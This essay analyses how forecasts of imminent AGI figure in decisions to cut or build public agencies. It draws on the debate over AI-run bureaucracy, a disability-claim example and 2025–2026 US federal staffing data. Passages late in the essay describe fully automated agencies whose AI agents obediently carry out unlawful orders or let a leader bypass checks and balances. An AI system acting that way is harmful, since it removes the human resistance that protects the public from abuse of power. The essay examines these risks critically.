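# How expectations of imminent AGI shape decisions to build or dismantle public institutions

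## What is expected, and what counts as acting on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as they do it. Some officials, advisers and researchers expect it within a few years, and a few think it already exists. This expectation has entered arguments about public institutions, which here means agencies, research programmes and sets of rules, together with the staff and knowledge that make them work. Some people argue that because AGI is coming soon, a government can close an agency whose job machines will do, let a slow research programme wait, or hold back a rule that would be out of date before it took effect. Others who share the forecast want governments to found new bodies while there is still time. Whether the forecast influences these decisions or only provides a respectable reason for them is a separate question.

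### AGI and transformative AI

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term AGI in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already coined it, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper. Researchers have never agreed on what the term means. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025) define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten areas of cognition, such as memory and reasoning, and GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, got 57%. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, instead measures how efficiently a system picks up skills on unfamiliar tasks. The same system can therefore count as AGI under one definition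 but not another, which is the central complaint of *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026).

The choice of milestone can shift a forecast by almost 70 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In the same survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

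By September 2026 the ambiguity had become a practical problem. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser (2026) reported that Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas dated AGI to the first large language models, years earlier, while Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, thought that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than today's models need.

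In 2016, Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects on the world, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The philosopher Toby Ord offers looser markers in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought: AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

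AGI could exist for years before any of this happened. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three points: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when organisations put it to ordinary use; and when productivity, jobs or national security measurably change. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. AI may well move faster, since software spreads through the cloud and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

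None of these thresholds is sharp, but Ord uses an analogy to argue that it still makes sense to prepare for them. Hikers see a mountain rising through cloud. They expect poor visibility inside the cloud and a view from above it, so they plan to rope themselves together and they bring cameras. As they climb, the haze thickens so gradually that nobody can name the step at which they entered the cloud, yet at some point they are plainly inside it and later they are plainly above it. The cloud represents AGI, and the clear air above it represents superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Ord grants that the concept of AGI becomes much less useful as AGI gets close, and thought in March 2026 that it was "already getting a bit misty".

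In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Broad Timelines*, a reader objected that Ord's own markers are no easier to pin down, since people will argue for years over whether AI could take over or whether job losses are permanent. The person who replied agreed that the markers are vague but saw no precise alternative.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the idea of an AGI threshold. They point out that the Manhattan Project had an unmistakable goal with immediate effects, and they argue that AGI has neither property. Defining AGI by its economic impact describes the state of the world, so no laboratory test can show in advance that a system meets the definition. Definitions based on humanlike inner workings are hard to apply because those workings are hard to observe, and definitions based on benchmark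 scores encourage companies to build systems that are good at benchmarks. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI should change nothing for policymakers.

This is a stronger argument against acting on announcements than against preparing. The hikers didn't need to know the moment they entered the cloud, but they would have if they had promised to sell their tents at that moment. A plan to close an agency "when AGI arrives" is a promise of that kind. Microsoft and OpenAI had made a similar promise in their partnership contract, which contained a clause that depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) records that in February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition of AGI still stood. By late April, Microsoft was describing payments that run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and praising the greater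 predictability of the new terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the clause was gone.

### Timelines

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over when AGI or transformative AI arrives. F(t) is the probability that it has arrived by date t. The median is the date at which F reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from the date at which F reaches 10% to the date at which it reaches 90%, leaving a 20% chance that arrival falls outside that range. The peak, or mode, is the most likely year of arrival, when F rises most.

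AI timelines are lopsided, so their peak and median need not coincide as they would in a symmetrical distribution with one peak. The event cannot happen in the past, which leaves little room on the early side, while the late side stretches out for decades. Ord illustrates this with the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, held in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The peak was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Even so, Kokotajlo is a leading figure among people with short timelines, who think much of the probability falls within about the next five years.

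Suppose an official hears "2028" and closes an office on the understanding that AI of this grade will take over its work by then. On Kokotajlo's own figures there is a 73% chance that it will not have come. (A weaker system might be enough for that particular office, but then the case for closing it does not need a forecast of AGI.)

A forecast date also needs a specified event. Kokotajlo's group forecasts several, including the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than give it up. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That date does not predict when a machine could run a benefits office.

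In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. An official who cites such a date as proof that regulation would come too late is arguing in a circle, because the forecast already assumes there will be no such regulation.

### Cutting, deferring, restructuring, building

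Officials who act on an expectation about AI can do four different things with an institution.

Cutting an institution means closing it, or removing so many staff that it can no longer do its work. Shortly after Donald Trump won a second term, a contributor to a Knight First Amendment Institute essay asked a person close to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk went on to lead, whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person called it a non-issue because AGI would happen in 2026.

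Deferring means putting off work on a problem because future AI should do it better or more cheaply. A health ministry would be deferring if it shelved a ten-year vaccine programme because it believed AI would soon design the vaccine in a week. People can easily confuse deferring with deciding against work because it would come too late. Ord, for example, for a time saw no point in writing another book because AGI seemed too near for a book to have any effect first. That reason would apply even if no AI ever wrote a good book.

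Restructuring keeps the institution but changes how it works or who does the work. For example, the US official in charge of defence research wants Pentagon employees to use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy.

Building means founding a new institution, such as the US AI Safety Institute. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI, described the institute as part of a foundation for technology that would arrive only after the Biden administration had left office.

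A deferral or a restructuring can become a cut. If a deferral lasts long enough, the team disperses, and the government has made a cut without deciding to. A restructuring can leave an agency with its name and building but very few people who know the work.

### "Already" and "soon"

Any of these decisions can rest on the claim that today's AI can already do the job or on the claim that AI will soon be able to. An official can check the first claim by running the system alongside the staff on a few months of real cases and counting the errors. The second can't be tested this way and is only as reliable as the forecast behind it. If today's AI turns out not to be capable enough, mistakes can show up within weeks, while the former staff may still be available to return. But when a decision relies on future AI that doesn't arrive as expected, the work goes undone, and each year of waiting leaves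 fewer people who could come back and do it.

The clearest evidence that managers act on what they expect AI to do soon comes from private companies. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*, surveyed executives and found that firms were cutting staff in anticipation of what AI might be able to do. According to HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, a report by the same pair found that 90% of organisations had already reduced or frozen hiring for the sake of future productivity gains.

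McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32% of survey respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations within a year, but a year later 14% said that it had. The share who expected a reduction in the following year then rose to 39%. These figures are managers' own estimates and cover companies rather than public institutions, but they show how much expected and reported job cuts can differ after a single year.

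The term AGI is loose enough that it is easy to slide from claiming AGI is coming soon to claiming it already exists. Once somebody like Huang announces that AGI is here, a plan based on expected capabilities appears to be based on existing ones, even though nobody has tried the system on the agency's files. The same confusion arises between the stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish, since a capability can already exist for the company that built it but be years away for a tax office with old databases and no contract to use it.

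Only the claim that AGI will arrive soon involves a timeline. A ministry that replaces translators with a translation program it has tested is acting on what the program can already do, so its decision isn't evidence that anyone there believes AGI is near.

### When the belief caused the decision

Four tests bear on whether a belief that AGI is near caused a decision:

1. The person who made the decision held the belief.
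2. That person stated it before the decision.
3. It appears in the reasons given, for example in the order itself, a budget paper or testimony.
4. The decision would have been different without it, whether in size, timing or form, or because nobody would have taken it at all.

The fourth of these is what "caused" means. The first is a necessary condition for it that people often skip. An adviser's enthusiasm shows little without some sign that it persuaded whoever signed the decision. The other two are evidence. Officials who fear that talk of AGI would sound absurd may keep it out of the paperwork, so its absence there weakens the case that it caused the decision but doesn't rule it out.

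Officials may also cite a belief that AGI is imminent when it did not influence their decision, because "technology will soon do this" is a more comfortable explanation than wanting to save money or disliking the agency. Wide uncertainty about when AGI will arrive makes this easier. Ord expects that many ministers who learn how uncertain the date is will believe whichever date they prefer within the credible range.

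The fourth test is the hardest to apply because there may be several causes, any one of which might have been enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay links speculation about AGI to DOGE but acknowledges that the cuts to the federal bureaucracy had "many overlapping causes". Useful evidence includes plans that predate the belief and comparisons between agencies whose work AI might plausibly take over and agencies whose work it could not. If both kinds lost the same share of their staff, the forecast probably did not determine which agencies were cut.

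In an invented example, a minister of agriculture closes a national soil survey with 300 staff. In January the minister tells a conference that AGI will come within three years. In June the ministry issues the closure order, with a paper justifying it on the grounds that AI will do all the survey's work by 2029. The minister seems to have held the belief, stated it before acting and given it as the reason. Then a journalist obtains a list, written by finance officials two years earlier under another government, that schedules the survey for closure that same June to save money. If the ministry was going to follow that list anyway, the closure fails the fourth test, and the forecast was an excuse. If the list had instead called for cutting 60 posts, and only the minister's forecast explained the increase to 300, the belief would not have caused the decision to cut, but it would have caused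 the loss of the other 240 posts.

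## Replacing government agencies with AI: the case and the reply

Anyone who would close an agency because they expect AGI must also believe that a machine could take over the agency's work and that the public would gain if it did. Two American writers on AI policy, Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball, have argued for much of this. Hammond is chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Ball later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Both hedge, and neither presents the argument as a list of premises, but all the steps are in their writings.

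### The case for replacement

The case for replacing agencies with AI begins with the claim that they belong to an earlier age. Ball wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that every institutional arrangement is an experiment, and that the twentieth century's was a government that could do anything given enough resources. He believes it has "largely failed", leaving bloated costs, an unhappy public and unsustainable debt. Hammond puts more weight on technology. In *The Narrow Path*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast interview, he said that industrialisation had made bureaucracies and welfare states necessary, and that another technological change of that size should bring institutional change to match. He suggested that some agencies may lose their purpose, asking whether the US would still need a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration if every car drove itself and nobody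 died on the roads.

Many people who want a smaller state want to cut its income, a strategy known as "starve the beast". Hammond, a libertarian when he arrived in Washington in 2015, came to distrust this strategy. In *DOGEmaxing* (2025), an essay for his think tank, he argues that cutting taxes and sabotaging services can leave a democracy with a bigger government. Government programmes feel cheap to voters when the state borrows to cover the gap, and when services work badly, the government compensates with more spending and rules. In his view, the size of the state follows public demand, so cuts that don't reduce that demand will not last.

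Hammond's alternative addresses what he calls the "transition problem". Scholars can explain reasonably well how a settled market or political regime works, but much less well how a society moves from one to another, as when the Soviet system gave way to capitalism. He proposes that governments first use information technology to improve and streamline their core services. That would make room for an "Uber for governance", in which competing private platforms take over public functions with the help of AI-run reputation scores and dispute resolution, much as ride-hailing apps displaced regulated taxis. In January 2025 he thought DOGE was at last carrying out this strategy.

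Improvement must come before withdrawal, and a government that dismisses staff first and looks for software afterwards is closer to starving the beast. Elon Musk attached no such condition. According to *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation*, an essay in The Regulatory Review that predicted the rush to automate would fail, Musk claimed that AI could painlessly replace a huge proportion of the federal workforce.

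The case for replacing officials with AI also assumes that a public agency exists to carry out its leader's orders. *Where We Are Headed* (Ball, 2025) describes how a chief executive's order degrades on its way down through a company. One manager misunderstands it, another dislikes it and carries out only half, and a third follows it literally in order to sabotage it. Ball expects AI agents to remove this problem from many processes and reduce it in others, because thousands or millions of them will readily do what managers tell them. He also observes that Republicans were promoting the theory of a "unitary executive", in which the president exercises the powers of the office absolutely, and that agents might make this more achievable than anyone had imagined. He presents this as a striking coincidence, not a recommendation, and it supports replacing officials only if one adds the assumption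 about what agencies are for.

Ball also expects agents to become good at office work because of how they can be trained. A language model that sometimes gets a task right can practise it many times while a program marks each attempt, and the training reinforces whatever worked. This is most efficient when attempts are easy to mark. A program can easily check whether an agent clicked the right button, but checking whether it filled in a form correctly ranges from trivial to very hard, depending on the form. Other models can mark a memo or a legal brief fairly well. Agents also become cheaper over time, and Ball compares the economics to a bright junior employee who asks for $10,000 a month this year, $1,000 next year and $100 the year after.

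In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) make the most ambitious version of the case because they ask what follows if AGI arrives in full, meaning a system that does at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on many kinds of mental work. Earlier researchers had advised governments to let AI act alone only on clear, repeatable and fairly simple decisions. They argue that AGI would make this advice obsolete, since "artificial bureaucrats" could also exercise judgement. Such systems would, almost by definition, outperform officials on scale, cost and quality, so good governance "would essentially demand" that these systems take over widely.

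They sketch two designs for an agency run this way. One is a single vast system that copies itself to work on many cases at once and shares information among the copies. This design is a response to what Herbert Simon, a political scientist and AI pioneer, called bounded rationality, meaning that people can weigh only a few options and have limited memory and time. The other keeps the classical bureaucracy that the sociologist Max Weber described, with defined offices, a hierarchy and written rules, and puts an AI agent in each office. Its promised advantages are speed, dispassion and consistency, so that people in similar situations get similar answers.

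Their most persuasive example is the tax audit. The US Internal Revenue Service audits people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, at a high rate, and the burden falls disproportionately on Black single mothers. Part of the reason is that software opens audits automatically, and it selects these claimants because their returns are simple enough for its fixed rules. A more capable system could plausibly reduce this harm, because it could consider the context before opening an audit over a minor discrepancy and could also handle the complicated returns of the rich.

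Hammond's last premise is that governments cannot stay as they are. Companies and citizens are adopting AI faster than the state is. Once everyone has an AI lawyer, everyone can sue, and courts that still employ human stenographers will not cope unless they adopt some form of AI judge. If they don't, Hammond expects private services to displace them. In a later interview with Forethought, he discussed Estonia as a model for government in an age of AGI, because software there can deal with the state directly through standard interfaces.

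### What the advocates concede

Ball is less confident about replacement than his "how high?" line suggests. In March 2025 he strongly doubted that jobs would be fully automated within the next few years, because even 99% reliability is far from 100%. Robotaxis had a better safety record than human drivers, yet their operator still employed people to take over when a car got stuck. He expected organisations full of agents to be more efficient but was not sure they would be better. With more control at the top, their performance might depend more on who was in charge.

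Hammond warns that a government that moves too early can get locked into inferior technology. The US government has usually followed large companies in adopting new systems, and he thinks it should do so again. He would let officials experiment first and write the rules once it is clear how they use the technology. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, he called DOGE "a huge mixed bag". He expects AI eventually to replace hundreds of thousands of federal employees, but he also described a health department whose staff could not share files with one another because they used different file systems, a problem that would have to be fixed before AI could do much of the work.

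Bullock and colleagues give the fullest treatment of the dangers to liberty. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are roughly balanced in power. The state must be strong enough to protect people's rights, but not so strong that nobody can restrain it. AGI could upset this balance by giving officials the means to watch everyone, or by giving private groups so much power that the state could no longer govern them.

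Even enforcing existing law perfectly could be oppressive. Drivers often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, and police officers decide whether to enforce the rule. Tesla's driving software learned the habit from human drivers, and in 2022 the company had to recall the software because of it. An AI that required people to stop fully every time would change what the law means in practice without any legislator voting for it.

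AI is also harder to hold accountable, because a government cannot punish it as it punishes an official. If many agencies use the same model, one flaw can produce the same bad decision in all of them. Bullock and colleagues expect that if AGI is controllable and nobody deliberately builds in decentralised control, a very small number of people will end up making the decisions, which they consider incompatible with a free society. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar raised the related worry that a leader with a vast, fast AI workforce might be able to bypass checks and balances, which developed over centuries to work at human speed.

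These concessions weaken the premise about orders. The half-hearted managers in Ball's example, who waste good instructions, also slow down bad ones. Bullock and colleagues respond by recommending hybrid agencies in which people keep meaningful oversight. Such oversight is hard to combine with the efficiency they promise, because an official who approves thousands of AI recommendations a day is unlikely to review any of them closely.

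### Bureaucracy as a way of handling information

Henry Farrell, a professor of international affairs, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, think the advocates misunderstand bureaucracy. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that besides passing orders down, agencies turn a society too complicated for anyone to grasp into something people can act on.

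The essay's central concept is coarse-graining, which means simplifying the description of a complicated thing by keeping some features and discarding the rest. Macaques, for example, exchange signals of submission that give the troop a rough shared ranking, so a monkey can decide whether to fight without remembering every past fight. Prices, census categories and inflation figures serve a similar purpose for millions of people. A large language model is also a coarse-graining, since it compresses an enormous body of text into statistical patterns. Replacing officials with a model therefore exchanges one incomplete summary of society for another, which may leave out different things.

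The details a summary omits can make some people richer and others poorer. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting each load. The grades helped honest traders, but they also allowed the owners of grain elevators to mix good grain with worse until the blend barely qualified for the better grade. Farmers felt they were losing money to the elevator owners but struggled to explain how, because the system looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have similar trouble explaining how an AI system has harmed them.

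They also draw on Simon, whom Bullock and colleagues had cited to support the opposing view. Simon argued that people cannot find the best solution to a complex problem, so they "satisfice", or look for one that is good enough. Organisations help by dividing up attention and knowledge, but their goals are seldom fully worked out at the top. Officials at every level revise the goals and the means as they discover what is possible.

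Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, called much of this process mutual adjustment. Suppose a city's water department plans to dig up a street that the roads department is about to resurface. Two engineers talk and postpone the resurfacing until autumn, and the mayor never hears about it. Lindblom thought that coordination from the centre might be only the visible part, and that most coordination happened through adjustments like this one. An AI that transmitted the mayor's orders perfectly would not have helped, because the mayor had given no order. Farrell and Shalizi quote Arvind Narayanan on a closely related picture of bureaucracy: "almost everything about this naive mental model is wrong".

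Lindblom's point is a stronger objection to Ball's picture than to that of Bullock and colleagues, who imagine AI agents in different agencies sharing information and bargaining with each other. Two such agents could have moved the resurfacing as easily as two engineers did. Farrell and Shalizi themselves see large benefits from AI inside agencies. Language models could translate between the jargons of the armed services, whose different terminology can cause serious coordination failures. The models could also combine paperwork in a Nebraska field office with statistics from Florida that nobody had thought to connect with it.

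### Goals that no calculation can reconcile

Farrell and Shalizi's most basic objection is that optimisation, the search for the option that scores highest on some measure, is hard to apply to public agencies because their goals often conflict. During the Depression, the US Work Projects Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. In the Second World War, the War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. In both cases, officials had no common unit for measuring the competing goals.

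A little algebra shows the difficulty. Let F(x) measure how well a policy x serves the first goal and G(x) how well it serves the second. A computer can find the policy that maximises

w × F(x) + (1 − w) × G(x),

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the first goal. For each value of w it can find a best policy. It cannot find w itself, because the weight expresses how much one group's needs should count against another's. Optimisation does rule out any policy that does worse on both goals than some alternative, and a better AI would rule out more of them. Among the policies that remain, more of one goal always costs some of the other. The computer scientist Ben Recht's summary, which Farrell and Shalizi quote, is that "you can't optimize a trade-off".

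Legislators often leave the weight open because they could not agree on it, so officials choose it. An advocate of replacement might answer that AI could learn the weight from the public. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could vote or comment on their behalf. These might provide a far more detailed record of people's wishes than an election does. But somebody would still have to choose a rule for combining the answers, and different rules favour different people.

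Even a single goal can be hard to measure. Farrell and Shalizi describe researchers at Netflix who tried to train a system to produce good art by maximising viewing hours. The system could increase those hours without making better art. An agency that judged its AI by claims closed per day would run the same risk.

### Slow adoption and freer officials

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object mainly to the timetable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but remained tools under human control. Like Sarma and colleagues, they treat inventing a capability and adopting it as separate stages. Adoption depends on how fast people and organisations can change their habits, and in high-stakes work it also has to wait for evidence of safety. They therefore expect AI's largest effects to take decades.

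Bullock and colleagues report a case that fits this account, although they expect AGI much sooner. Researchers tested a model that helped a tax department detect fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist. The department still responded late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the flags, a problem that a more accurate model would not have fixed.

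In a November 2025 article, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, but that strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be. The normal-technology view is therefore a reason to expect that agencies will need their staff for a long time, but it does not show that they always will. Someone who accepts this view has little reason to dismantle an agency in a hurry. Hammond also expects governments to adopt AI slowly, but he concludes that private services will bypass them.

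Another group of reformers agrees that government is too slow but wants to give officials more freedom rather than cut their jobs. In *Recoding America* (2023), Jennifer Pahlka, the founder of the civic technology organisation Code for America, describes how layers of procedure lead capable people to build things they know will not work. A technology manager at the Department of Veterans Affairs told her that if someone asked his team for a concrete boat, they would build one. Pahlka wants agencies to hire people with the right skills, cut procedure and let the people who deliver a service help change the policy behind it.

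In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a post in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, Farrell says this programme is very different from DOGE's. DOGE's supporters want the bureaucracy to respond to the people at the top, and they see AI as a cure for inertia and resistance below. The reformers trust officials more and want them to respond to the public and to each other. Farrell admits that the reformers have a "murkier" idea of what AI is for. Their approach also gives officials more discretion, so officials may treat similar people differently, a risk Weber recognised.

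Some reforms would help both programmes, and both could use the same software. The Biden administration disclosed more than 2,000 uses of AI in development across the federal government, including damage assessment after disasters and the detection of fraudulent medical billing, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and Civil Service Purges*. These uses supported officials, and the idea of replacing them was new. Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025) argues that AI could still do useful work, such as analysing regulations on a large scale, but that nobody should expect objectivity from a system whose operators have already decided that they want deregulation.

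### One disability claim

A hypothetical disability claim illustrates where the two sides actually disagree. A 49-year-old roofer with a back injury and severe, unexplained fatigue applies to the US Social Security Administration for disability benefits. The agency first checks whether she earns too much to qualify. It then asks whether she has a severe condition that will last at least a year or end in death, and whether that condition matches, or equals in severity, one on its list of disabling impairments. If there is a match, the agency approves her claim. If not, it asks whether she could still do her old job and, if she couldn't, whether she could do other work that exists in the national economy.

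Ordinary software can check her earnings. The case for AI is good for the medical evidence, which may run to hundreds of pages from several clinics. A language model doesn't need to be AGI to find the relevant scans and test results and compare them with the list, and the agency can measure its accuracy on files that experienced staff have already decided. Applicants often wait months for an answer, so speed would be a benefit.

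Deciding how many hours the roofer can sit and concentrate is harder. Her doctors disagree, her fatigue varies from week to week, and no later measurement will reveal the correct answer. Ball's training method requires a standard for grading the model's attempts. If the agency uses past decisions, the model learns to repeat past examiners' habits, including their mistakes. If the agency uses appeal results, the model learns only from the cases of people who had the strength or legal help to appeal. A much more capable AI might reason better about the medical evidence, but nobody could confirm this by checking its answers against known correct ones.

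Long-standing guidelines already sort applicants into rather crude categories based on age, education, skills and the physical work they can still do. A roofer with a high-school education and no transferable skills, who can do only seated work, will generally qualify at 50 but not at 49. An AI could replace the age cutoff with a finer judgement about whether a particular applicant could learn a new job. That would be an improvement, though applicants might find it harder to understand why they were turned down and to challenge the decision.

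The roofer's unexplained fatigue tests another part of the reply. Farrell and Shalizi cite research by Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein on "street-level algorithms", systems that decide individual cases. A human official can use a strange case to refine what the policy means, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has learned, sometimes with great confidence. Agencies do learn this way. In 1999, Social Security issued a ruling on how to evaluate chronic fatigue syndrome, which had no entry on the list. But an examiner with too many files may also miss what is unusual about the roofer's case. Much of the criticism would not apply to an AI agent that could telephone her doctor, notice that the case fitted no category and refer it to a policy office.

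Suppose now that the system is very good, and estimates from everything in the file that the roofer has a probability p of meeting the legal test. Let R be the harm of wrongly refusing someone and A the harm of wrongly paying someone. Refusing her has an expected cost of p × R, and paying her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A. The agency should pay when

p > A / (A + R).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, the threshold falls to 0.25. At p = 0.4, the roofer gets nothing under the first threshold and a pension under the second. More medical evidence might change p but could not show which threshold is right.

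Better AI would make this dispute matter less but would not end it. If p were usually close to 0 or 1, fewer claims would fall between the two thresholds. But extra examinations take time that sick people may not have, and "unable to work" is partly a legal standard on which reasonable people differ even when they know all the facts. An agency staffed by people also has to choose a threshold, and its hundreds of examiners probably choose slightly different ones. An automated agency could publish a single threshold and apply it to everyone, which is a real point in favour of replacement. Farrell and Shalizi's argument about trade-offs shows that the AI cannot choose the threshold on its own authority, but it does not refute this point.

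Central control would also make the threshold easy to change. If a president ordered human examiners to put fewer people on benefits, they would delay, argue and perhaps leak the order to the press. In the automated agency, somebody could raise the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 overnight, and every claimant between those values would lose. The perfect execution Ball describes and the centralised control that worries Bullock and colleagues are the same property of the system.

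### What better AI would and would not fix

Several of Farrell and Shalizi's objections depend on the limits of current models. They cite work by Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026), who found that language models tend to become incoherent "hot messes" the longer they reason, and that making the models larger does not readily fix this. They add that a model may give different answers to officials who word the same question differently, that developers update the largest models only at long intervals, and that nobody can see exactly what a model has filtered out. For these reasons, they tentatively bet that AI-run bureaucracy will prove less controllable than its critics fear and its supporters hope. But these limits are a poor basis for predicting what agencies will look like in 2040, because new training methods or better tools for inspecting models could remove any of them.

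Their claim about rare cases is harder to classify. They argue that training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse results in unusual situations, and that this will also be true of future AI. The political scientist Daniel Berliner, whom they cite, sees the problem in public consultations, where language models can group thousands of similar comments but tend to miss the one that raises a new problem. The trade-off may well be permanent, but its size can change. If a future system made fewer mistakes on rare conditions than human examiners do, the roofer would have no reason to prefer the examiners. Researchers are also working on ways to measure the uncertainty in a model's output. Conformal prediction, for example, produces a range of answers consistent with past data instead of a single answer, and an agency could send every claim with a wide range to a person.

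By definition, an AGI that matched people at every kind of decision would handle unusual cases at least as well as they do. Bullock and colleagues assume such a system exists and ask what a government should do with it, while Farrell and Shalizi doubt that anything descended from current technology will fit the description. Their doubt is a good reason to keep the examiners until somebody has tested the system on real claims, but it does not show that the examiners would still be needed afterwards.

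Missing and false information would cause problems for any AI. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvest, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. A capable AI might have detected the exaggeration from other evidence, but only if somebody had collected it, which local officials had strong reasons to prevent. Farrell and Shalizi expect the same struggle over information when leaders judge their subordinates by AI-generated reports, because the subordinates write many of the documents that the AI summarises.

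Better AI could make it easier for leaders to use government agencies unlawfully. In *Liberty by Design* (2025), Jordan Ezra Fisher points out that institutions often avoid illegal acts because their employees might refuse to take part or might alert the public. A fully automated institution has no such employees, and the more reliably its agents follow instructions, the less likely they are to resist unlawful ones. Engineers could build agents that refuse unlawful orders and report them to a court, but somebody would have to decide which orders the agents should refuse. The leader whom those refusals are meant to restrain would have a strong interest in making that decision.

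## Cuts to US federal agencies, 2025–2026

In 2025 the US government shed more than a tenth of its civilian staff, and some critics suspect that belief in imminent AGI was part of the reason. DOGE pushed the cuts through with the White House budget office and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. The staffing figures are reliable, but there is much less good evidence about motives. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is a partial exception, because the Treasury Secretary publicly said what he expected AI to do there, and auditors have since measured some of the results.

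### What the government cut and what it restored

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, collected staffing data from 22 large agencies for *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). Between December 2024 and January 2026, their combined civilian workforce fell 11.3%, from 2,268,585 to 2,012,614. About 378,000 people left, while the agencies hired about 127,000. All 22 agencies shrank, but by very different amounts. The table shows some of the largest and smallest changes, along with several agencies that do a lot of office work. The figures for USAID, the foreign aid agency, come from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) because USAID did not answer GAO's request.

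| Agency | December 2024 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAID | 4,895 | 258 | −95% |
| Department of Education | 4,273 | 2,326 | −45.6% |
| General Services Administration | 13,391 | 8,467 | −36.8% |
| Office of Personnel Management | 3,037 | 2,006 | −33.9% |
| Department of the Treasury (includes the IRS) | 117,063 | 86,461 | −26.1% |
| Social Security Administration | 57,952 | 49,988 | −13.7% |
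| Department of Defense | 778,188 | 695,248 | −10.7% |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 480,075 | 445,256 | −7.3% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 231,337 | 229,342 | −0.9% |

Formal layoffs accounted for about 2% of the departures, nearly all of them at the departments of Education, State, and Health and Human Services. Far more people, about 129,000, left through deferred resignation, which OPM first offered on 28 January 2025. Employees who accepted could go on paid leave until they left the government, in most cases by the end of September. Some may not have felt free to refuse, since the administration was also telling agencies to prepare for layoffs.

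Courts and Congress reversed some of the dismissals, though often not for long. Two district courts ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate employees still in their probationary period, but higher courts suspended the orders. In November 2025, Congress cancelled the layoffs that agencies had started since 1 October and blocked new ones until the end of January.

GAO could not tell how many of the 127,000 new hires were returning employees. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service, instead matched people who had taken deferred resignation with later hires in the same part of an agency and the same occupation. It had found 20,557 matches by June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Rehired for Over 20K Roles After Deferred Resignations, Analysis Finds*. The replacements were on average 1.4 pay grades more junior, and about 63% had never worked for the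 federal government. Agencies hired 8,642 people into such roles between February and August 2025, before the experienced employees had formally left.

In *Last Year's Workforce Reductions Were Real*, OPM replied that even this count covered only 14.7% of the people who took the offer, and that the true number of replacements was probably much lower because the occupational categories were so broad. That is a fair defence of the programme's size, but it doesn't address the complaint that agencies paid experienced people to leave jobs that still needed doing.

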